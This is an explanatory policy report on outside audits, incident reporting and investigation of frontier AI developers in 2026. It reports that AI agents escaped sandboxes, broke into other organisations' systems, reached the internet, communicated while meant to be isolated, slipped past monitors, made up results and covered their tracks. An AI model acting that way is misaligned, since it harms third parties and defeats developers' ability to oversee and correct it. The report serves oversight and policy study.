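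The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, but it does not have to. These powers could overcome the main limitation on outsiders in the July case, where investigators saw only what OpenAI had agreed to show them. A member of the public cannot issue an alert, but a researcher with good evidence could try to persuade the panel to issue one. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also complain directly to the AI Office.

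### Who must undergo an audit

Illinois is the only one of the three states that will require frontier developers to hire an outside auditor. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes SB 315, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require this. From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers must have an annual audit by someone with no financial interest in them, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier. They must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report within 30 days and send the report to the state.

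The provision quoted by Charnock and colleagues requires an independent audit of whether the developer has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks. In its framework, a developer must explain how it manages several kinds of risk, including those from using its models internally. An auditor could therefore ask whether staff followed the company's own rules when they found agents on a forbidden message board and let the test continue. OpenAI's agreement with the investigators in the summer excluded that question. But a developer whose framework makes only vague promises could pass an audit even if its models are unsafe.

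The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, which is closer to the testing that METR and AISI do. Signatories can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if they cannot find a suitable evaluator.

An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final Act dropped the audits and requires developers only to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to summarise how far they were involved in assessing each new model.

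In September 2026 the state passed two laws about auditors. Under SB 813, a state agency has until 2028 to set criteria for approving *independent verification organisations*, auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly does not require developers to hire one. An approved organisation can charge the company it assesses market rates, provided the payment does not depend on the result. It must report annually to the legislature on its methods and on changes to its governance and funding, but it does not have to report its findings about individual developers.

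A developer might still choose an audit because it could help in court. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, SB 813 makes an audit that met the state's standards relevant but not conclusive evidence. This also gives developers a reason to prefer a lenient auditor.

AB 1405 addresses part of that problem. From 2029, auditors will have to register with the state before offering audits covered by the law, and the public will be able to report auditors' misconduct, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors cannot accept a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version would have made them wait 12 months after the audit, much like the rule for some American bank examiners. Without that wait, an auditor could still hope to be hired by the company soon afterwards.

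Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, list similar efforts elsewhere. Connecticut's pilot programme can select up to five independent verification organisations. A bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. Kalkar and colleagues also argue that a finding should apply only to the version and uses that the auditor examined. By that standard, an annual audit is better suited to checking a developer's procedures than its models, which may change several times between audits.

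### Why the White House accord is different

September's White House Accord on Super Intelligence also calls for an external auditor and, according to the Associated Press, covers internal controls and a board committee. But the accord is voluntary. It doesn't give regulators the power to fine a signatory that hires no auditor or ignores the auditor's findings, or courts the power to order it to comply. The same is true of Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to host embedded evaluators.

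SB 53 could make some of these promises enforceable. It requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company wrote the accord's external audit into its framework and then skipped the audit, the Attorney General could sue. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their frameworks vague and make their boldest promises in speeches and accords.

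Outsiders can compare a developer's actions with its framework, but they cannot bring a case under SB 53 themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that in February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the Act when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it believed it was in compliance, and the Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

### Would compulsory reports make developers look less hard?

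A report to a regulator can lead to a fine, a lawsuit or a leak, so a company's lawyers have good reason to make it as short and vague as possible. A duty to report may also discourage developers from looking for failures, because SB 53's 15-day limit starts only when the developer discovers an incident. If a company had to report every failure it found in a search like Anthropic's, it might search fewer transcripts.

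SB 53 partly answers this objection. It keeps reports out of public records and does not penalise a mistaken statement about catastrophic risk if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith. But it doesn't bar the Attorney General from using a report against the company that filed it. There is little evidence yet on how developers respond, because the duties are new and the reports are secret.

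Aviation shows how a stronger promise to protect people who report mistakes can work. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a ridge near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots but not other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the programme in 1976.

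Pilots, air traffic controllers and others now send more than 100,000 reports a year to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, where staff remove identifying details before adding the reports to a public database. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within 10 days, the FAA will generally not impose a penalty. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or pilots who have broken the rules in the previous five years.

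A similar system for AI could collect the near misses that SB 53 leaves out, such as the three times Google's Gemini broke into a company's systems and stopped. If Google had reported these incidents in May or July, other developers could have learned to check their tests without waiting for a newspaper report. Irregular could also have filed a report without naming its clients.

The comparison has limits, though. Removing a pilot's name from a report hides one person among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so removing a developer's name hides much less. Pilots also risk their own lives if nobody fixes a hazard, whereas an AI developer's failures may mainly hurt other people. Finally, aviation supplements confidential reports with mandatory ones. American airlines must immediately notify federal investigators of an accident, and the investigators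 publish their findings.

Confidentiality also does more to discourage defensive writing than to make developers search for model failures. A pilot usually notices when something goes wrong in the cockpit, but a developer may not learn that its model broke into a company unless it looks. An Illinois auditor could check whether a developer had done the searches it promised in its framework, but SB 315 lets the developer decide how much searching to promise.

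## Whether developers act on outside findings

An auditor or evaluator can find a fault in a model, but usually only the developer can fix it. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler looked for public evidence that developers act on such findings. They examined 179 findings that pointed to a significant risk. For 154 of these, or 86%, they found no public response from the developer that was specific, proportionate and credited to the finding.

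Developers may have fixed some of those flaws without saying so. Even when a company announces a change, as several did after the incidents of summer 2026, it can be hard to tell whether an outside report prompted it.

### How the study counted findings and responses

The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They extracted the findings and narrowed them down in stages.

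| Stage | Findings | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 | – |
| Adverse findings | 211 | 19% |
| Adverse findings that met the significant-risk criteria | 179 | 85% |
| Significant-risk findings without an adequate public response | 154 | 86% |

An adverse finding had to be an empirical result about an identifiable model or developer, and it had to describe something that might be a credible safety hazard under frontier developers' own public safety frameworks. Relying on these frameworks makes it harder for a developer to complain that the researchers judged it by someone else's standards, but leaves out harms the frameworks don't cover. The researchers set the significant-risk criteria in advance, which guards against choosing the findings most embarrassing to the companies.

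A company response counted only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and attribute it explicitly to the finding. Deciding whether a response was proportionate still takes judgement. A strict reader would say, for example, that blocking one wording is too small a response to a report of a general jailbreak. The 154 findings may therefore include some that drew a vague or partial reply.

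Developers also had much longer to respond to some findings than to others. They had more than three years to act on a finding from March 2023 but less than four months for one from August 2026. The findings were also not independent, since reports contained about two and a half each on average. A developer could answer several findings with one new safeguard or leave several unanswered by ignoring one report.

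Governments did little in response to outside findings. The Belfer Center researchers documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action. Policymaking is usually slow, so that count may rise for the more recent findings. So far, the figures suggest that developers have decided almost entirely for themselves whether to act.

### Quiet fixes and missing ones

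A developer that fixes a flaw without saying so falls into the same category as one that ignores it. The researchers allow for this by concluding that there is limited public evidence of developers consistently responding in ways outsiders can attribute and verify.

Developers may keep a fix quiet because describing a new safeguard can help attackers get round it, and because crediting an outsider means admitting that the flaw existed. Retraining a model changes many behaviours at once, so even the developer may not know which report led to a particular improvement. Developers also make some fixes before the public sees the model. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle in which developers test, fix and test again before deciding whether to release a model.

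A developer may also think a finding does not call for a fix. OpenAI's playbook describes many ways an outside test can mislead, and Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to generalize results much beyond the test's settings. But a developer with a good objection could publish it for outsiders to judge.

Studies of other companies have the same difficulty. *Unmitigated?* (2026), which measures what the world's largest companies disclose about AI risks, gave 178 of them a chance to correct its record of their public documents. It still probably underestimates what they do in practice, but it also warns that a company that acknowledges a risk has not necessarily done anything effective about it.

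The 86% figure leaves open what share of the flaws developers fixed. Suppose they properly fixed a share *r* of the 179 flaws, and published and credited a share *d* of those fixes. If all 25 documented responses were real fixes, then *r* × *d* = 25/179, or about 0.14, so *r* is about 0.14/*d*.

| Share of fixes that developers published and credited (*d*) | Share of flaws fixed (*r*) |
|---|---|
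| 100% | 14% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 25% | 56% |
| 14% | 100% |

The study does not establish which row is closest to the truth. The last is hard to believe, because developers would have had to fix every serious flaw and stay silent about six out of seven. The first is also unlikely, because developers have reasons to keep quiet. The 25 documented responses could even overstate the number of successful fixes, since a developer can announce a mitigation that does not work.

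The 86% is more informative about what a customer or regulator can find out. For most of the serious findings, the developer's public statements did not show whether it had dealt with the problem.

### Separating quiet fixes from inaction

The most direct way to find out would be to repeat the original tests. Suppose, as an invented example, that evaluators retest a random 50 of the 154 flaws and find that 20 no longer occur. If the same proportion held for all 154, developers would have quietly fixed about 62 of them, bringing the total to 87 of the 179 flaws, or 49%. The 95% Wilson interval for 20 out of 50 is about 28–54%, so the overall share fixed could plausibly be from 38% to 60%.

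The evaluators would also need to retest similar flaws that nobody had reported, because newer models may improve for reasons unrelated to the reports. If 25% of the unreported flaws had also disappeared, the reports could account for only about 15 of the 40 percentage points.

In their replies to GAO's covert chatbot tests, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI told the agency about improvements to their safeguards, according to IBTimes UK. But GAO had not told the companies about the tests beforehand, so any improvement they made before learning of the results was not a response to the tests.

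Developers can fix a flaw before anyone knows it is dangerous. In October OpenAI disclosed a vulnerability in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says that Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, when nobody knew the error was a security problem. There was no new release at the time, so people using the released version did not get the fix. A researcher who looked only at the source code would have counted the flaw as fixed, even though it was still in the released software.

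Retesting shows whether a flaw has gone but not why. Finding out why would require the developer's dated records of when a report arrived, who considered it and what they changed. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a company document its corrective actions and justifications, and send them to both its independent verifier and the body that oversees verifiers. The verifier would then retest the system and check that the correction had not caused related faults elsewhere. The company and the overseer would receive the full findings, and the public would get a statement of the evaluation's scope, result and limitations. If that statement also had to include whether each correction had passed its retest, researchers could count fixes directly in a study like the Belfer Center's.

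Public benchmarks such as Gray Swan's tracker could make it easier to check whether developers act on outside reports. If a developer's failure rate dropped sharply soon after a report while its competitors' rates stayed the same, the report would be a plausible cause. The tracker would have to test successive versions of each model in the same way. Its first results are from December 2026.

### JFrog's software fix

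The clearest response to a private report in the summer of 2026 came from JFrog, a software company. On 6 July, OpenAI told JFrog about the weakness in Artifactory that OpenAI's agents had exploited. JFrog announced fixes 21 days later, on 27 July, in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026). Its cloud customers were already protected, but those running their own copies had to install an update.

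OpenAI's report best explains why JFrog fixed the flaws. JFrog has not said whether anyone exploited them outside OpenAI's test, so there was no known harm to its other customers. Press coverage also explains little, because OpenAI did not publicly name Artifactory until 28 July. JFrog may have worked faster because it expected Artifactory to be named, but it still needed the report to know what to fix.

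The public record is fairly good by the standards of AI. According to The Hacker News' *JFrog Confirms OpenAI Models Exploited Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* (2026), several entries for Artifactory appeared in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities on 27 July. They list the affected and corrected versions, so customers can check whether their own copy is affected. At least three of the entries credit OpenAI researchers.

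Neither company has said which entries, if any, describe the flaws the agents used. OpenAI refers to one previously unknown flaw and JFrog to several. Outsiders can see that OpenAI reported problems and that JFrog fixed some, but they cannot tell which fixes relate to the incident.

### OpenAI's August pause

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week halt in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it ran smaller tests. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* notes that this was narrower than the word "pause" implies. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI had also restricted tests of frontier models that could run code or reach outside tools.

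OpenAI has given more than one explanation for the pause. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and, separately, early evidence that the company's coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. OpenAI told reporters the same day that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had underscored their urgency (Fortune, 2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) linked the pause more directly to the model that had escaped its sandbox.

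The order of events gives some reason to doubt OpenAI's remark to reporters. The warnings in June and early July interrupted its testing for a few days at most. The long pause came only after agents attacked OpenAI's infrastructure again and the company learned that they had also broken into Hugging Face.

But the evidence about Astra came in the same few weeks, and a company expecting a more capable hacker would want tighter controls even if its agents had never accessed Hugging Face. The two causes can't be separated using the dates. The press was also covering the break-in throughout this period.

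The outside investigators' published report cannot have caused the August pause, because it came out eight days after the announcement. Their work might still have contributed, since they had already shown OpenAI drafts, but neither account identifies a safeguard that OpenAI adopted because of their findings.

OpenAI estimates that its new controls, whatever prompted them, would add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some aspects of training, according to Fortune. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August lists further plans, including tighter network access, more monitoring of models' written reasoning, regular automated security tests and a centralised process for responding to incidents. CyberScoop reports that staff will get an alert within 30 minutes if monitoring detects a problem, and that work will stop automatically if the problem remains unresolved.

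The automatic stop seems well suited to the summer's failures, but its effectiveness depends on who decides that a problem is resolved. Under the new rule, staff who misjudge an alert, as they did on 27 June, could still let a test continue.

### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. OpenAI's disclosure, an outside report about another company's models, contributed to these decisions by prompting the search in which Anthropic found its own break-ins. The victims Anthropic reached had not noticed anything, so neither complaints from them nor press coverage of Anthropic's failures can explain why it started looking.

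Anthropic most likely paused because of what it found. AISI's 4 August report of unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in a separate test gave it another reason. The report came too late to prompt the search, but it may have made the pause longer or broader.

Halting external evaluations made sense while nobody was sure that the test environments were sealed. It also gave outsiders fewer chances to find new flaws, so such a pause is not purely a gain for safety. But Anthropic and OpenAI both said after the incidents that they would expand their work with outside evaluators, according to NPR.

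### OpenAI's September pause and the patches nobody checked

OpenAI paused again about 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The August safeguards had not prevented another escape, although OpenAI says it contained this one. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

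OpenAI says an event in its own systems triggered the pause. The company spent part of the pause having teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its services. These let agents escape their sandboxes, move between systems, communicate when they were meant to be isolated and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they found and reported flaws to the software's makers. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open the possibility of a more difficult one.

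On 22 October, the outside organisations METR and Redwood Research disclosed several vulnerabilities they had found inside OpenAI during a pilot review earlier in the year, The Straits Times reports. One could have allowed agents to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards.

METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a list of specific faults, and OpenAI says it fixed them. No known attack had used these faults, and the details became public only afterwards. OpenAI might have found the same faults in its own security work, but this is still better evidence that it acted on an outside finding than either of its pauses.

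METR and Redwood had not verified the patches when they published. OpenAI's assurance also covered only faults that affected production safeguards, so it did not necessarily cover every weakness in the company's internal systems. Under the Belfer Center's definition, an assurance that OpenAI gave only to the evaluators would not count as a company response, even if every patch worked.

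## The case for independent disclosure, premise by premise

METR and Redwood could publish the faults they found at OpenAI because OpenAI had let them in to look. Supporters of independent disclosure want outsiders to examine models and publish failures routinely, whether or not it suits the developer. Their argument has five premises:

1. Developers miss some serious failures.
2. Developers do not reliably publish the failures they find.
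3. Outsiders can find and prove some of these failures.
4. Publication leads developers to correct failures, or helps other people make better decisions.
5. These gains exceed the costs.

Someone can accept that outsiders demonstrate real failures and still reject the case for independent disclosure, because publishing a failure might change nothing or do more harm than good.

### Developers miss some serious failures

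Anthropic did not know for months that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, and its first search missed one of the four cases. Few people dispute that developers miss failures, but there is disagreement about whether outsiders are the remedy, since developers could search harder themselves.

Developers are already trying to improve their own safety tests. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a 13 November paper in which Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops. In October OpenAI described testing its monitors against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to evade or disable them. Developers can also test a model throughout its training, when most outsiders have no access. If developers' methods keep improving,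 outsiders might have few failures left to find.

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that self-evaluation is not enough, because companies under competitive pressure design tests to confirm that a model is ready for launch rather than to find as many failures as possible, and because familiarity with a system creates blind spots. This goes too far, since Anthropic found its break-ins by searching its own records, which no outsider could have done. The paper also cites CrowdStrike's count of more than 90 organisations where attackers put malicious prompts into working AI tools during 2025. Tests before release could not have caught those attacks, but this supports monitoring released products, which developers can also do.

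The flaws that outsiders found in Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring of their own agents are better evidence that developers miss things in systems they know well.

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by comparing two separate counts, and the same method could show how many failures developers miss. Suppose a developer finds 40 serious failures and outsiders searching separately find 20, with 8 on both lists. The developer has found 8 of the outsiders' 20, or 40%. If it has found the same share of all failures, there are 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100 in total. The two lists together contain 52, so neither side has found the other 48 or so.

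The method assumes that each side is no more likely to find a failure the other side found than one the other side missed. But both would probably catch the obvious failures, which would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. Outsiders can't do this calculation for a real developer without a full list of the failures that developer has found.

### Developers do not reliably publish what they find

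Google kept three break-ins quiet for about seven weeks after Irregular told it about them, until a newspaper found out. One such case shows that developers don't reliably publish failures, but not how often they stay silent. The public record can't show how often either, because it leaves out every failure that a developer has kept secret. The theory of voluntary disclosure predicts that companies will conceal some failures when outsiders can't tell whether a company has anything to hide, but it doesn't predict how many.

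A developer can defend its silence by arguing that it has told everyone who needs to know. Google had told the three companies and the federal authorities. Even some supporters of outside scrutiny accept part of this defence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and take expert judgement to interpret.

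California legislators, among others, could have used the information in August, when they discussed the limits of the state's reporting law. The public record at the time contained no such incident at Google. Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold the details of a failure, but a much weaker reason to withhold the fact that it happened. Brundage and colleagues conclude that independent experts should examine the confidential material and publish findings that others can rely on.

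The break-ins reported in the summer were only some of the known cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR's Frontier Risk Report had by May documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping a sandbox, making up results or covering their tracks. It is unclear how many of these incidents the developers would have published on their own.

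### Outsiders can find and prove some failures

Outside investigators found altered transcripts at OpenAI, and GAO got usable attack plans from four chatbots. Most doubts about this premise concern the quality of the science. Anka Reuel, a PhD candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. She called the situation "a mess" and said results vary more as evaluators move from a single model to a system and then to several agents.

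Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one of the investigators at OpenAI similarly acknowledged a lack of good ways to understand what AI is doing when many agents work together. More access would not necessarily solve this, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests.

These difficulties matter more for estimating a failure's rate or explaining its cause than for proving that it happened. The premise is only that outsiders can prove some failures, so it holds as worded, but several proposals for a standing role would require outsiders to do much more.

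They would also need more people and better access. Brundage and colleagues find that most outside assessments still rely on public information and released products. These rarely show the exact conditions of a developer's test, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad results. Money may be less of an obstacle than it was, at least for METR, the best-known evaluator. According to its *Updates* page, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August.

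### Publication leads to correction or better decisions

The Belfer Center found that 86% of serious outside findings drew no adequate public response. Critics can argue that publishing may achieve little if developers seldom respond visibly. The clearest corrections in 2026, JFrog's software fixes and the patches OpenAI says it made to its safeguards, also followed private reports and were made before publication, so publication could not have caused them.

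The case for publication therefore depends more on the people it informs. OpenAI's announcement in July set off the searches that revealed failures at Anthropic and Irregular's other clients. No private report to OpenAI could have had this effect. OpenAI needed Hugging Face's evidence to make the announcement, but it was still a self-report, so it supports the case for publication more than the case for independence.

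Customers could also use outside findings. A company choosing a model to run unsupervised would presumably care how widely cheating rates differ between models in Gray Swan's tracker. UA.News reports that Gray Swan keeps editorial control of the conclusions. It is too early to tell whether customers have changed suppliers because of the tracker.

Staufer and colleagues argue that audits work only if the tests are technically rigorous and somebody uses the results to make decisions. By that standard, publication is most likely to help when a customer, insurer, regulator or competitor is ready to act on it.

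### The gains exceed the costs

Publishing a failure that nobody acts on has all the drawbacks of disclosure and few of the benefits. The drawbacks also vary a good deal with how outsiders work and what they publish.

The most direct drawback of disclosure is that it can help attackers. *The Watchtower Imperative* cites a CrowdStrike finding that attackers had weaponised 42% of exploited vulnerabilities before public disclosure. Secrecy did not protect those targets. In the other 58% of cases, though, disclosure apparently came first, and attackers may have learned from it. Outsiders can reduce the danger by withholding the method, as GAO did.

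*False alarms* are harder to avoid because a harmful action can have an innocent cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a bad action alone does not prove misalignment, in the sense of a model knowingly acting against its developer's intent. Researchers who have looked closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations, but Anthropic's first explanation in the summer was too generous to its models. Both are reasons to investigate before announcing a motive.

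A second check can make flags much more reliable. Suppose 50 of 1,000 suspicious transcripts show real misalignment, and a reviewer flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. That gives 45 real cases and 95 false alarms, so a flagged transcript has only a 32% chance of showing real misalignment. If a second reviewer checks the flagged transcripts with the same error rates but makes mistakes independently, they will flag about 40 real cases and 10 false alarms, which raises the chance to 81%. Two reviewers who use the same AI model to read transcripts might make the same mistakes, and then the second check would add much less.

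Wider access also creates security risks. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) warns that remote evaluations are vulnerable to model theft, manipulation and leaks, including by nation-states. METR (2026) disclosed, after two incidents of its own, that evaluators are attractive targets.

In March 2026, attackers stole a key to METR's account for public models. A METR researcher had put the key on a personal cloud server, and a faulty app had silently turned off the server's login check. The attackers used credits worth about $600,000 over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its tests normally use a lot of compute, the developer had provided the credits for free, and the key had no spending limit.

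In May, hackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models began probing METR's public systems. METR's website had a flaw at the time that could have exposed unpublished data, including output from sensitive models that METR had put in the wrong database. An independent researcher found the flaw and told METR, which took the affected feature offline and paid a bounty. METR believes the hackers never discovered the flaw and that neither incident exposed sensitive information.

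METR had told the affected developer about the March theft, but it did not publish an account of either incident until 31 August. That was at least four months after it discovered the theft, compared with the seven weeks Google took to disclose its break-ins. METR's case differs from Google's in that no model had misbehaved and METR had not damaged anyone else's systems. Still, evaluators have some of the same reasons as developers to delay bad news, so a standing role for them should include a duty to disclose their own failures.

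Another drawback is less candour from developers. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* quotes the sceptic Thierer, who says disclosure mandates can backfire by producing information of little use, and that reports could lead to lawsuits. He prefers a narrower focus on critical incidents. Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a policy organisation, replies that a well-designed reporting system reduces a company's legal risk, because a company that is sued must show it acted reasonably.

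Both could be right about different companies. A developer that reported and fixed a problem would have a useful record to show a court, while one that ignored a warning would have created evidence against itself. American law partly avoids this problem in transport by barring the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in suits for damages.

Finally, a weak evaluation that finds nothing can give false assurance. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

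Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models have a serious flaw, and that sound models always pass. A strong test that catches 90% of the flawed models would let 20 through, and about 2% of the models that passed would be flawed. A weak test that catches 30% would let 140 through, and about 15% of the models that passed would be flawed. Even the weak test provides some information, since 20% of all the models are flawed. The harm comes when customers treat a pass on the weak test like a pass on the strong one. Evaluators can limit this by reporting how likely their test was to catch the flaw, but they often do not know this likelihood.

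### Five possible roles for outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, proposes the smallest role for outside assessors. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessment as a complement to internal safety work, not a replacement for it. Developers bring in assessors when they expect outside assessment to be most useful. The assessors may repeat the developer's tests or review its reasoning, test the model with their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks, such as in biosecurity.

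The Forum acknowledges the limits of each method. A review of documents, for instance, shows how a developer intended its safeguards to work, not how they work in practice. OpenAI's playbook similarly describes outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. The arrangement is quick and keeps sensitive information within a small group. Its main weakness is that the developer decides whether an assessment happens, and a developer with something to hide has the least reason to ask for one. The Forum does not propose a duty to publish the results either.

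*Graded audits*, which Brundage and colleagues propose, would give outsiders a more regular role. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. They would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction. Each audit would have one of four assurance levels:

| Level | What it means | Status |
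|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, which relies heavily on information from the company | Recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a fuller view of the company | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Greater assurance, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
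| AAL-4 | Enough assurance to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An audit's conclusions would lapse when its main assumptions stopped being true, for example after a major change to the model. An "auditor of auditors" could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues model this body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies.

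The paper has authors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and many universities, though authorship did not mean endorsing every claim. Some work for organisations that could become auditors, so they have a professional interest in the proposal as well as relevant experience. The proposal's weakest point is that no audit level available today can rule out deception by the company being audited.

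*Licensed verification organisations* would have a narrower job. In the scheme Kalkar and colleagues describe, a government or a body it recognises licenses independent experts to check a particular AI system against set requirements. Lawmakers would decide which risks and uses need checking. For example, a model might need verification to screen job applicants but not to draft emails.

The idea has support from both American parties. Besides the laws in California and Connecticut, Virginia has asked a state commission to study whether such organisations would be feasible and useful. An Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence, and a draft federal bill would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation license organisations to assess frontier models. Kalkar and colleagues cite a poll by Fathom in which 67% of Americans had a positive impression of the concept. They also cite a survey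 in which respondents rated a mix of verification and other mechanisms at least as highly as verification alone.

The weakest point in the case for independent disclosure is the lack of agreed requirements to verify. Until they exist, the companies with the most expertise will strongly influence the content of those requirements. Kalkar and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could serve the industry it is meant to check.

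In July 2026, METR called for developers to keep systematic records of incidents and for *independent researchers to investigate the root causes* of the worst ones, or at least to review the developer's investigation in depth. The main questions, according to The Decoder, are how the agents reasoned, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would then look for the cause in training and ask whether the developer's planned remedies would address it.

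A full investigation would require much more access than the investigators got at OpenAI. They would need to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects this to take weeks or months, and suggests publishing narrower findings sooner. The weakest point is that someone has to notice the incident, and the developer then has to agree to the investigation.

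*A federal investigation board* could investigate without a company's agreement. Common Dreams reports Arnold and Llerena's objection that everyone who examined the July break-in did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), that can compel documents and testimony and work with experts such as METR. In its letter of 31 July, *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), Public Citizen asks Congress to open its own investigation and consider independent oversight, though neither request would necessarily require a permanent board.

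A board could determine how OpenAI's staff had handled the warnings, a question that OpenAI's terms excluded. Its main weakness is that it could explain a failure but not make anyone fix it.

### Powers that AI evaluators lack

The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up could make AI companies act more consistently on outside findings. American practice provides an example of each:

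| Mechanism | Example from another industry | Usual position of an AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The NTSB can subpoena records and witnesses | Needs the developer's agreement for anything that is not public |
| Response | The Secretary of Transportation must answer the NTSB's recommendations in writing within 90 days | The developer can ignore the finding |
| Remediation | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order a food recall, and bank regulators can order a bank to stop unsafe practices | Can only recommend a fix |
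| Verification | Government inspectors based at nuclear power plants can check repairs on site | Needs the developer's agreement to check internal fixes |
| Follow-up | The FDA can require further studies after a drug goes on sale | Work often stops at the end of the agreed assessment |

On-site inspection is also routine in drug manufacturing and food hygiene, as Charnock and colleagues point out.

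Not all of these bodies have every power. Congress charges the NTSB with investigating every civil aviation accident in the United States, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't order them.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) made 74 findings and 50 safety recommendations after investigating a midair collision that occurred near Washington in January 2025. In February 2026 it told Congress that a proposed law, the ALERT Act, would not implement many of the recommendations, including one to require a collision-warning technology (NTSB, 2026). The next month it thanked committee leaders for accepting its technical help, after which they revised the bill (NTSB, 2026). The Board could put pressure on Congress and on the Federal Aviation Administration, which has the power to order changes to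 aircraft. An AI investigation board would have no equivalent federal regulator to carry out its recommendations.

The comparison with aviation also fails because a crash is hard to miss, so investigators know when to start work. In the Anthropic case, the first victims had not noticed the intruders. A board modelled on the NTSB would investigate the failures that came to light but could do little about the rest.

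Supporters of stricter rules often prefer the comparison with drugs. In *AI Companies Can't Grade Their Own Homework*, Forum AI describes a medicine that its maker had tested for appearance, fragrance and flavour, but not for safety. A 1938 American law then required companies to prove that drugs were safe before selling them. Forum AI's business is evaluating AI systems, so it would benefit from similar rules. Sexton (2026), writing for the think tank Third Way, also wants the government to vet the most powerful models before release.

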